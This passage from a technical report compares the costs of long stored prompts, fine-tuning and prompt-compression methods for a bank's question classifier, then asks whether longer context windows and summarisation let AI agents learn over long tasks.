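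Based on those times, fine-tuning needs about 69,000 queries to make up for its slower setup, because each query takes 0.112 seconds instead of the 0.147 seconds it takes with the stored prompt, a saving of 0.035 seconds. The table gives the break-even points for the other methods and models. All of these break-even points are minimums, because Xiao and colleagues give the training times only as "more than" 20 or 40 minutes.

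| Model and examples | Break-even against retrieved examples, read afresh | Against a stored prompt | Against a stored prompt with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 30,000 tokens | 1,100 queries | 2,300 | 8,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 tokens | 1,700 | 52,000 | 80,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 90,000 tokens | 1,000 | 69,000 | 137,000 |

For Llama 3.1, the stored-prompt figures are fairly close to the operation count. For Llama-2, the operation count gives about 80,000 queries, while measured time gives 2,300. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so the arithmetic can't explain the gap. The gap comes mostly from memory traffic, because a chip has to fetch each key and value from memory before using it, and fetching can take longer than the arithmetic. Llama-2 stores keys and values at the full width of 4,096. Llama 3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in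 which four of the parallel units in an attention layer share one set of keys and values, so it stores only 1,024 numbers for each. Xiao and colleagues name this as a major reason stored prompts became competitive.

The last column refers to their own method, Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention, which builds on the block experiment by Bertsch and colleagues. It uses the same blocks of 50 examples and the same limits on attention, and stores a reusable cache for each block. For each query, BM25 picks the most relevant 30% of the blocks, and the model attends only to their stored keys and values. Accuracy stays within about a point of the full prompt at 90,000 tokens. In a test with Llama-2, removing the links to neighbouring blocks cut average accuracy from 82% to 27%.

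Xiao and colleagues report that this method still took less total time than fine-tuning after 100,000 requests. Their rounded times support this for the 90,000-token prompt, but with Llama-2, those times imply that fine-tuning takes less total time after about 8,400 requests.

The setup and query times in this comparison may come from different hardware, because the paper states in one place that every method with 90,000 tokens ran on an A100 chip and in another that all fine-tuning ran on an L40S. The time per query would also change for both methods in a busy service, which handles many queries together and so spreads the time spent fetching the model's weights over all of them.

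### Costs that neither calculation includes

A cache takes up much more space than LoRA matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B, one token needs 32 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes, or 131,072 bytes. A 90,000-token cache takes about 11 GB, while the LoRA matrices for the same task take 0.01 GB. A company with 1,000 tasks would need about 11,000 GB for caches, compared with 10 GB for LoRA. But the company can delete a cache and rebuild it in 13 seconds, while rebuilding a LoRA model takes another training run.

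The break-even point also assumes that one training run is enough. Bornschein and colleagues ran 15 for each task to find good settings, which would multiply the training cost and the break-even point by 15. Changes to the task have a similar effect, because the bank has to reach the break-even point again each time it retrains. If it revises its categories every month, fine-tuning is cheaper only if it gets more than 69,000 questions a month. The sparse method handles changes well, because a new block of examples depends on only a few others and the existing caches stay valid.

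### Storing most of the examples and choosing the rest

In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025), Golchin, Chen and colleagues from Google and the University of Arizona cached a large fixed set of examples. For each query, they retrieved the 20 most similar examples and placed them after the cached set.

They estimated the cost from attention alone. If $c$ is the number of stored tokens, $s$ the number in the 20 similar examples and $t$ the number in the question, the costs are proportional to

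$$\text{all examples read afresh: } (c+s+t)^2 \qquad\quad \text{mixed: } c(s+t) + (s+t)^2$$

Dividing one by the other gives $(c+s+t)/(s+t)$, so the saving equals the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its unstored part. With 200 examples of 100 tokens each and a 100-token question, the whole prompt is 20,100 tokens and the unstored part is 2,100. The saving is therefore 9.6-fold, which matches the paper's claim of up to tenfold. By the same formula, however, the mixed prompt takes about 21 times as much processing as a fully stored one, because the model must process 2,100 new tokens instead of 100.

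Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with prompts of up to 200 examples on logical inference, question sorting, mathematics and choosing software tools. The mixed prompt consistently beat a random one and did as well as or better than the best of the other selection methods, because the gains from similar examples shrink as more are added. On TREC-fine, choosing every example by similarity barely improved results after 50 examples, while adding random examples still helped between 150 and 200.

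A variant replaced the random part of the cache by sorting the test questions into clusters and storing the examples closest to the centre of each. This requires knowing roughly what customers will ask, though a bank could use last month's questions. Google's models are proprietary, so all the cost figures were calculated from the formulas rather than taken from measured running times or actual bills.

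### Prices at the end of 2026

Most companies pay per million tokens rather than per operation, and tokens already in the cache have a lower price. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol costs 5% of the normal input price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists \$8 per million input tokens and \$0.20 for cache reads, or 2.5%. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, charges 1 yuan for new input and 0.02 yuan for cached input outside peak hours, or 2%. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* gives the cached price as \$0.003.

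The table applies these prices to a prompt with 90,000 tokens of examples. Models split text differently, so the real token count would vary somewhat from model to model.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Stored input, per million | One query, read afresh | One query, prompt stored | 10,000 queries, prompt stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | \$8.00 | \$0.40 | \$0.72 | \$0.036 | \$360 |
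| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$8.00 | \$0.20 | \$0.72 | \$0.018 | \$180 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | \$2.00 | \$0.10 | \$0.18 | \$0.009 | \$90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | \$0.10 | \$0.01 | \$0.009 | \$0.0009 | \$9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | about \$0.15 | \$0.003 | \$0.014 | \$0.0003 | \$2.70 |

Filling the cache costs extra, and the cache expires. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 1.25 times the input price for a five-minute cache and twice the input price for a one-hour cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. To keep its examples stored around the clock on GPT-6.2 Sol, the bank would fill the cache twice a day at \$0.45 a time. Each query then saves about \$0.17, so caching saves money overall from the sixth query of the day. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, and this discount combines with caching.

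Cached tokens can make up most of a bill even though each one is cheap. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes agents that spent about \$1,760 writing computer-checked proofs for a mathematics competition. Cache reads made up 95% of their 1.9 billion tokens and 51% of the cost.

The size of the discount also determines when a short prompt of fresh examples is cheaper than a long stored one. On GPT-6.2 Sol, 90,000 stored tokens cost as much as 4,500 new ones, or about 160 bank questions with their labels. On Claude Fable 5.2, they cost as much as about 80 questions. A prompt of 50 similar examples retrieved for each query would therefore cost less than the long prompt on either model, and on Banking-77 short retrieved prompts did at least as well as long ones with small models. Golchin and colleagues' mixture, which adds fresh examples to the stored prompt,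 is also cheap, since adding 20 bank examples on Sol raises the price of a query by about 12%.

### Fine-tuning the bank's model

To compare the dollar costs of fine-tuning and prompting, the bank needs one company that sells both for the same model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, does this for its own models and several other open-weight ones. Its training service uses LoRA, and its *Models & Pricing* lists prices for training, input, stored input and output. The company retired Llama 3.1 8B in June 2026, so the example has to use newer models.

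Thirty passes over 90,000 tokens come to 2.7 million training tokens. Training Inkling 2 Small, one of the company's own models, costs \$1.50 per million tokens, or \$4.05 in total. Reading 90,000 tokens costs \$0.027 uncached and \$0.0027 cached, so fine-tuning breaks even after 150 uncached queries or 1,500 cached ones. The table shows the same calculation for other models whose context windows can fit the prompt, assuming that a fine-tuned version costs no more per token to use than the original.

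| Model | Cost of 30 passes | Break-even, examples read afresh | Break-even, prompt stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | \$1.99 | 67 queries | 335 queries |
| Inkling 2 Small | \$4.05 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | \$11.08 | 176 | 882 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | \$13.45 | 249 | 1,245 |

If the model rereads the examples for every query, the break-even point calculated from prices is within a factor of three of the 90 queries calculated from the operation count. If the prompt is stored, the price-based break-even point is lower than the operation-based one by a factor of at least 60. Using a stored token takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic needed for a new one, but Thinking Machines charges a tenth or a fifth as much. Some of the difference must pay for memory, which the operation count doesn't include.

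Whether fine-tuning is cheaper depends more on the provider than on the model. Thinking Machines charges \$0.12 per million stored tokens for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while DeepSeek charges \$0.003 off-peak. At DeepSeek's price, the \$13.45 spent on the training run would pay for the stored prompts in about 50,000 queries.

At low volumes, these sums are all small. With 1,000 questions a day on Inkling 2 Small, the stored examples cost \$2.70 a day, so fine-tuning would pay for itself on the second day and then save about \$985 a year. That might not cover an engineer's salary for two extra days spent preparing the data, choosing settings and checking the new model. With 100,000 questions a day, fine-tuning would save nearly \$100,000 a year and be well worth the extra work.

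The fine-tuned model also has to run somewhere. Thinking Machines has a waiting list for production use of its hosted service. A bank could instead rent an H100, a powerful AI chip. One cloud provider charged \$3.85 an hour for one in September 2026, or about \$92 a day. For \$92, the bank could send GPT-6.2 Sol about 10,000 queries with the stored prompt. At fewer than 10,000 queries a day, renting a chip just for this task costs more than using the long prompt, even if the training was free.

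A provider can end the saving early by retiring the model. OpenAI charges existing customers \$25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, so 30 passes over the bank's examples would cost \$67.50. But OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and all its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, and at Luna's listed prices, \$67.50 would cover the cost of including the stored examples in 75,000 queries. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the weights doesn't face this deadline.

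### What a long prompt does to the price of an answer

In the dollar calculation, an output token costs the same after a short prompt as after a long one. Most price lists work this way too, but the provider's own costs vary with prompt length. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured these costs at Nvidia in *You don't need long context*. They ran three open-weight models on groups of 8 or 16 H100s, with prompts already in the cache, and increased the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest output the memory allowed. They chose prompt lengths at random up to a maximum, which they varied.

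Raising the maximum context length from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens made each output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. This is because longer caches leave room for fewer requests at once, and the chips have to fetch more data for each token they produce. On a desktop machine handling one request at a time, the delay between tokens roughly doubled for several models. The extra cost per output token hardly matters when the answer is a category name, but it matters a great deal when the model writes a summary or reasons at length before answering.

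Some providers pass part of this on. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, the input price doubles from \$4 to \$8 per million tokens when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, and the output price rises from \$20 to \$30. All of Banking-77 comes to roughly 274,000 tokens, so leaving out about 100 of its 10,003 examples could cut the input cost from \$2.19 to \$1.09. For its recent models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one.

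Belcak and colleagues recommend avoiding long prompts. They stored long inputs as files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol open the parts they needed with ordinary search commands. Across seven tests, accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher than with everything in the prompt, and the estimated cost fell by a factor of 4 to 233. The researchers estimated the savings with their own model of what providers would charge if prices reflected context length, rather than from actual bills. Most of the tests use questions about documents in which a few passages contain the answer, so they provide little evidence about prompts made of solved examples.

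### Models that need less memory for a long prompt

Developers are also reducing the memory that long prompts need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 552 billion weights that accepts a million tokens. The part of its cache that grows with the prompt takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what its predecessor needed. That is 0.9 GB for a million tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B would need 131 GB if it could accept that many. The bank's 90,000 tokens would take 80 MB instead of 11 GB.

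Most of the reduction comes from sharing one set of keys and values across several layers and storing them with 4 bits per number. For each new token, the model attends in detail to only a small selection of the stored keys and values, plus the most recent text. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million therefore increases the work per output token by only a quarter. With that figure, the earlier calculation gives a break-even point of about a million queries for 30 passes over the bank's examples, even if the stored prompt filled the whole window.

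Reading new text is also cheaper, because the model uses 8 billion of its weights for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. The developers say cache charges often make up a large share of agents' costs, and DeepSeek advertised the smaller cache as a way to cut those charges. In early September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed \$0.007 per million stored tokens for the previous model. Two days later, the price fell 57% to \$0.003, while the price of output fell only 9%.

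## Can a long prompt be converted into something cheaper to reuse?

Researchers can convert a long prompt into changes to the model's weights or into a smaller cache, and the model often answers nearly as well as it does with the full prompt. With one possible exception, these methods don't reduce the number of examples the bank has to collect, because the conversion starts from a prompt that already contains them. They also require some training, either for each new prompt or once for each model. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

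### Training the model to do without its prompt

Context distillation uses two copies of a model. The teacher has the prompt and the student doesn't, and training adjusts the student until it answers as the teacher would. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the usual steps when the prompt is a document:

1. A model writes questions about the document.
2. The teacher answers them with the document in its prompt.
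3. The student gets the questions without the document, and trains to give each token of the answers the same probability as the teacher did.

Probabilities carry more information than a bare answer. If the teacher gives "failed top-up" 70% and "reverted top-up" 25%, the student also learns that the two are easy to confuse.

One weakness is that the student practises on the teacher's answers but later has to continue its own. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore had the student write the answers and used the teacher to score them. For a question $x$, a prompt $c$ and a student's answer $y$, training reduces

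$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they agree. Only the teacher's side contains $c$.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | Student writes the answers |
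|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones in every row. The comparison is a little unfair because the distilled models also trained on thousands of similar questions, though without correct answers. The mathematics and Sokoban prompts were notes that a model had written about its own earlier attempts. Ye and colleagues picked the best notes by testing them on further problems, including 1,000 in mathematics, so they still needed a way to check answers. The notes were at most 16,384 tokens long. Each new prompt needs a new training run.

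A bank with labelled examples can train a model on them directly. Distillation makes more sense if the bank also has many unlabelled questions for the teacher to answer, or if its prompt is a manual, which contains no questions and answers to train on.

### Training a small cache

*Cartridges* applies the same idea but trains a KV cache instead of the model's weights. The method cuts a long text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens and uses generic prompts, such as a request for a summary, to have the model write questions and answers about each chunk. It then creates a small cache from the first few hundred or thousand tokens of the text. Training adjusts the cache's keys and values until the model answers with this cache as it would with the relevant chunk in its prompt.

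On average, the trained caches matched the full prompt with 38.6 times less memory, which let a server produce up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The method also works on texts longer than the model's context window. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 128,000-token window used a cache trained on a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang grammar book. The model scored 11 chrF points higher with the cache than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its prompt, and about the same as with a hand-picked extract of 60,000 tokens.

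The self-written questions are essential. With a cache trained on the text itself, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered other questions badly. With the material stored in LoRA matrices instead, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the matrices grew, whereas larger caches barely affected it.

Training one cache took about half an hour on eight H100 chips, while an ordinary cache of 90,000 tokens takes 13 seconds to fill. At the earlier rental price of \$3.85 per chip per hour, the training comes to about \$15, slightly more than the LoRA runs priced in the previous section. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

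How far a text can shrink depends on what is in it. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one cache per document for Qwen3-8B and gave the model the right cache for each question:

| Documents | No text | Full text | Cache at 1/2 length | 1/20 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
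| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

Compressing the support notes to a hundredth of their length did not lower the score, but the same compression cut the score on the financial reports, which are full of figures, by two thirds.

Combining caches is harder. *Cartridges* reported that two separately trained caches worked together without further training. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded the caches of all 20 patients at once, accuracy dropped from 73.6% to 26.0%, which is worse than having no records. Training the caches together, so that the model sometimes had irrelevant ones loaded, raised accuracy to 77.8%. A company that keeps adding documents may therefore have to keep training.

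### Compressing examples in a single pass

Those experiments used documents. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compressed labelled examples, including the bank's. One copy of the model processes the examples. A second copy starts with a fixed number of blank "memory tokens", which draw information from the first copy at every layer. The original model, unchanged, then attends to these memory tokens instead of the examples.

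The table shows accuracy on Banking-77 for Mistral 7B, starting from about 6,000 tokens of examples:

| Tokens the model attends to | As many examples as fit | All examples, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 83.5% | |
| 2,000 | 74.8% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 59.2% | 75.4% |
| 768 | 54.1% | 75.4% |

Only about 28 Banking-77 examples fit into 768 tokens, too few to cover all 77 intents, while the compressed version draws on about 220. That difference explains much of compression's 21-point advantage. On TREC, which has only six labels, the two methods were within a point of each other at the same size. The study doesn't compare compression with 28 retrieved examples, which would be a much stronger baseline on Banking-77 because retrieval helps most when prompts are short.

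Compressing a new set of examples takes no further training, but building the compressor took 80 to 160 billion tokens of ordinary text for each model. Compression also loses detail. In early tests on translation from languages with little written text, where the model needs exact words, it made the results worse.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network that reads a document once and outputs LoRA matrices for the main model. The network imitates context distillation without a training run for each document. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) did the same for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work of this kind had 14 billion. To save money, they first trained most of their network on models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The final stage, on the large model, took three days on 64 H200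 chips.

They tested whether the model could reproduce a document it had never seen, predicting each token from the correct text before it. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, it got 84.9% of tokens right with the generated matrices and 63.4% without them. At 8,192 tokens, beyond the lengths used in training, the advantage almost disappeared, and at 16,384 the matrices made the model far worse.

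This is the best evidence that the approach can work on a large model, but it is weak evidence that the approach is useful, because Devine and colleagues didn't test whether the model could answer questions about the documents. They note that names and numbers are the hardest tokens to store, so the 15% of errors may include many of the facts a user would ask about. Also, 4,096 tokens would hold only about 150 of the bank's examples.

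### Changing the weights while reading

Test-time training skips the separate conversion step. The model trains on its prompt as it reads it, so the text ends up in the weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, call their version TTT-E2E. The model reads $b$ tokens, about 1,000, and predicts each one from the text before it. It then updates some of its weights $W$ once and reads the next batch:

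$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_t(W_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, $\nabla\ell_t$ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the model can use anything earlier only through the updated weights. The updates affect only the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers also has a fixed part that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

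An ordinary model gains little from such updates because it wasn't trained for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights so that the model would predict well after updating. For each training text, the program simulates the updates and calculates how different starting weights would have changed the resulting predictions. With texts of 8,000 tokens, this made training 3.4 times slower than normal.

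A TTT-E2E model with 3 billion weights predicted a 128,000-token text slightly better than a model with full attention and read it 2.7 times faster. Most of the advantage in prediction came from the early tokens, and it was small by the end. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, TTT-E2E is 35 times faster at 2 million tokens.

TTT-E2E is poor at exact recall. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. NVIDIA expects people to keep using search alongside the method for such details. The method therefore looks like a poor fit for the bank, since models classify questions mostly by finding similar examples in the prompt. But Tandon and colleagues didn't test labelled examples, and the method might be better suited to a task that depends on a general pattern.

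The possible exception mentioned at the start keeps the whole cache and uses more computation to improve it. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.2 billion weights to pause after each stretch of text and process it again, improving the stored keys and values each time. On unfamiliar computer code, a model that processed everything twice predicted as well as an ordinary model given 2.1 times as much preceding text. With four passes, the factor was 2.4. If this carried over to labelled examples in large models, a prompt could need fewer examples. Training takes roughly two or four times as much computation, but generating text with a long prompt takes only 3% to 8% longer.

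### Training once for many tasks

A company with many tasks could instead train one model to be better at using examples, then give it a different prompt for each task. He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Fine-tune Once*, trained Mistral 7B with LoRA on prompts built from 29 datasets, with up to about 1,500 examples in each prompt. As in the combined method of Bornschein and colleagues, the training program measured the error on every answer in the prompt, so one long prompt gave practice with every number of examples from zero upwards. They then tested the model on 14 other datasets, with examples in the prompt but no further training. Three of them were:

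| Training | Banking-77 | Clinc-150 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Other tasks, no examples in the prompt | 84.0% | 88.6% | 44.2% |
| Other tasks, five examples | 87.2% | 96.1% | 45.6% |
| Other tasks, many examples | 88.5% | 96.8% | 47.8% |
| The task itself | 91.2% | 97.8% | 51.6% |

The model came within three points of task-specific fine-tuning on the two sorting tasks. But training with many examples scored at most about two points higher than training with five, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on long prompts.

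The 33-point gain on Banking-77 is also hard to believe. Khatri and colleagues got 83.5% from the same version of Mistral without fine-tuning, using only 6,000 tokens of examples. Measured against that score, the gain would be five points. However, Khatri and colleagues chose examples evenly across the intents, and the two studies may have scored answers differently.

Some of the benefit requires similar tasks in the training data. When He and colleagues removed all classification datasets, the trained model did worse on Banking-77 than the untrained one if the prompt had fewer than 200 examples, and better if it had more. Without summarisation datasets, the trained model's improvement on summaries almost disappeared.

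The estimated training time is about 70 hours for the shared run and one hour to fine-tune for a single task, so the shared run saves training time only after about 70 tasks. It doesn't shorten the prompts. A model fine-tuned for one task took about 80% as long per query as the shared model, even when the shared model's prompt was cached.

The choice of examples during such training also matters. Malu and colleagues found that random examples taught models to ignore related ones, while similar examples alone encouraged copying. To check for copying, they put a paraphrase of the question in the prompt and shuffled the answers among the examples so that each had the wrong one. A model that judges relevance should give the answer now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may give any of the others. Blind copying became rarer as training went on with random or mixed examples,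 but stayed more common with similar ones alone.

These prompts held at most five examples, and five random examples rarely include a close match. A thousand random bank questions would usually include several, so many-shot training might avoid the problem without a special mixture. Malu and colleagues didn't test prompts that long.

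## Could longer context windows let AI agents learn on the job without retraining?

Longer context windows can partly let AI agents learn on the job over a single working day. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Its weights stay fixed while it works, but it does better on a 12-hour task if it can build on its earlier attempts, and a longer window raises its score by a few more points. Learning a job over months is much harder. No leading model has a window large enough for months of work, and the summaries that agents write to save space often lose instructions that a manager would expect a new employee to remember.

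### How many tokens is a job?

Today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after release. One remedy would be to keep updating the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has argued that very long context windows could be another. If a window could hold months of an agent's work, the agent could learn from its past mistakes without retraining, the way a model learns from demonstrations. Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, and thought this could happen very soon even if they grew at a fraction of that pace.

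Its first estimate covers an agent that records its screen, taking two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each. A million tokens then last

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2 \times 250} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about half an hour. Ten million tokens last 5.6 hours, and 10 billion last 231 days, which Epoch AI rounds to eight months. Those are 24-hour days. At eight hours a day, 10 billion tokens would cover 694 working days, or more than two and a half years.

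Text takes up far less space. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks in words for six hours at 125 words a minute, which adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. An agent may reach 35 million tokens sooner than a person would. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run on some long software tasks produces several hundred thousand tokens. At 350,000 tokens per run, an agent would get there in 100 runs.

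Epoch AI also gives reasons for doubt. Models can become incoherent long before their windows are full. When managing a vending machine business in one test, they sometimes stray from the task and lose large sums. Employers would also have to record much more of their work digitally. A text record may leave out much of what an experienced worker knows, although a trained cache, like those in the previous section, might hold more of it.

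### Have windows kept growing 30-fold a year?

They haven't. Most of the growth happened in about a year, between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Date | Model | Window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| Early 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 |
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |

Epoch AI's example of a modern model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025 with a context window of a million tokens. A year of 30-fold growth would have taken that to 30 million. The eight models that Belcak and colleagues list for comparison in November 2026 have windows of 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. Sandlund cites developers who advertise 10 million and even 100 million tokens, but according to Epoch AI, Google withheld a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost.

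From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, context windows grew about 2.4-fold a year on average. At that rate, they would reach 35 million tokens in four years and 10 billion in more than ten. At 30-fold a year, they would reach those sizes in about one year and three years.

Cost may not rule out the smaller of the two, 35 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for stored tokens, keeping that many in the prompt would cost \$7 per step, or \$1,400 a day for an agent that takes 200 steps. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, the same use would cost about \$21 a day. Epoch AI also observed that models were getting better at using the windows they had, and later results support this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has near-perfect retrieval scores at up to a million tokens.

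### What a longer window adds over 12 hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, measures how much agents learn during a long task. Its 134 tasks include speeding up software, writing computer-checked proofs and reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves. An agent works for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a hidden judge that returns a score or comments.

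An agent's score can rise without learning, because more attempts mean more chances of a lucky one. To account for this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. It either worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback, or made six two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so an agent with fixed weights does learn from experience, at least within a day.

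On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token window after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could keep notes and other files, so the longer window provided a benefit that files didn't replace. For comparison, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 9.1 points after twelve hours on the full benchmark.

The longer window's lead shrank slightly as the hours passed. If the longer window helps by storing experience, its lead should arguably have grown as the shorter window overflowed more often. Perhaps the notes gradually made up for the lost history, or most of the useful experience comes early. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect a much larger benefit after months.

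Agents have also become much faster learners without longer context windows. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which different models made similarly good first attempts, then measured how many points each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, mainly because newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. In the main experiments, the GPT agents worked within 256,000 tokens.

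### Summaries instead of the full history

Belcak and colleagues, the Nvidia researchers whose cost measurements appeared earlier, think agents don't need long windows. Besides their file-search tests on long documents, they tested long tasks, in which the agent's own history fills the window. Whenever that history passed a set length, the agent wrote a summary and started a fresh conversation containing only the task and the summary, a technique called compaction. Across six benchmarks, with limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, accuracy ranged from 3.7 points below the full-history version to 5.6 points above it. Estimated costs fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

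In the most extreme version, the agent wrote a new summary after every single action:

| Model | Task | Full history | Summary after every action | Median length of full history, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixing software bugs | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Command-line tasks | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixing software bugs | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 |
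| GPT-5.6 Sol | Command-line tasks | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 |

This works remarkably well, but the last column shows that most of these tasks didn't need a long window. They are therefore weak evidence about an agent with months of history.

Belcak and colleagues accept that summaries lose information, so an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses will eventually forget an early one. They propose keeping the whole history in a file that the agent can search. This works when the agent knows what to look for, as with a coin toss, but less well for a preference that a manager mentioned once in March, because the agent may not realise there is anything to look up.

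Salle and colleagues varied how long an agent's history could grow before the agent summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and found no measurable difference in the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. They argue that benchmarks make summaries look safer than they are, because the goal of a benchmark task never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out.

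Rules are different, because they often exist only in the conversation. In one benchmark, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original program. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. That test used only two programs, but records of real people working with coding agents show a similar pattern. In those sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

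Software could keep the original instructions word for word, which would fix the first case. A user's corrections along the way are harder to preserve, and much of what a new employee learns comes from such corrections.

### Models that manage their own context

In most products, the software decides when to summarise. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), also from Nvidia, tested leaving that decision to the model, which could replace any part of its history with a summary and retrieve the original later. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 90 questions about US government finances rose from 21% to 56%. The benefit was smaller at higher limits.

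Other models benefited less from the option. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other three models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to summarise too early unless prompted to wait. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, this lowered their scores by about 8 points compared with automatic summaries. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports similar differences among seven models. Astra 6 and Fable 5.1 had mixed results, although their costs fell by 26% and 17% in one set of sessions. Haiku 5.5 never summarised in six sessions.

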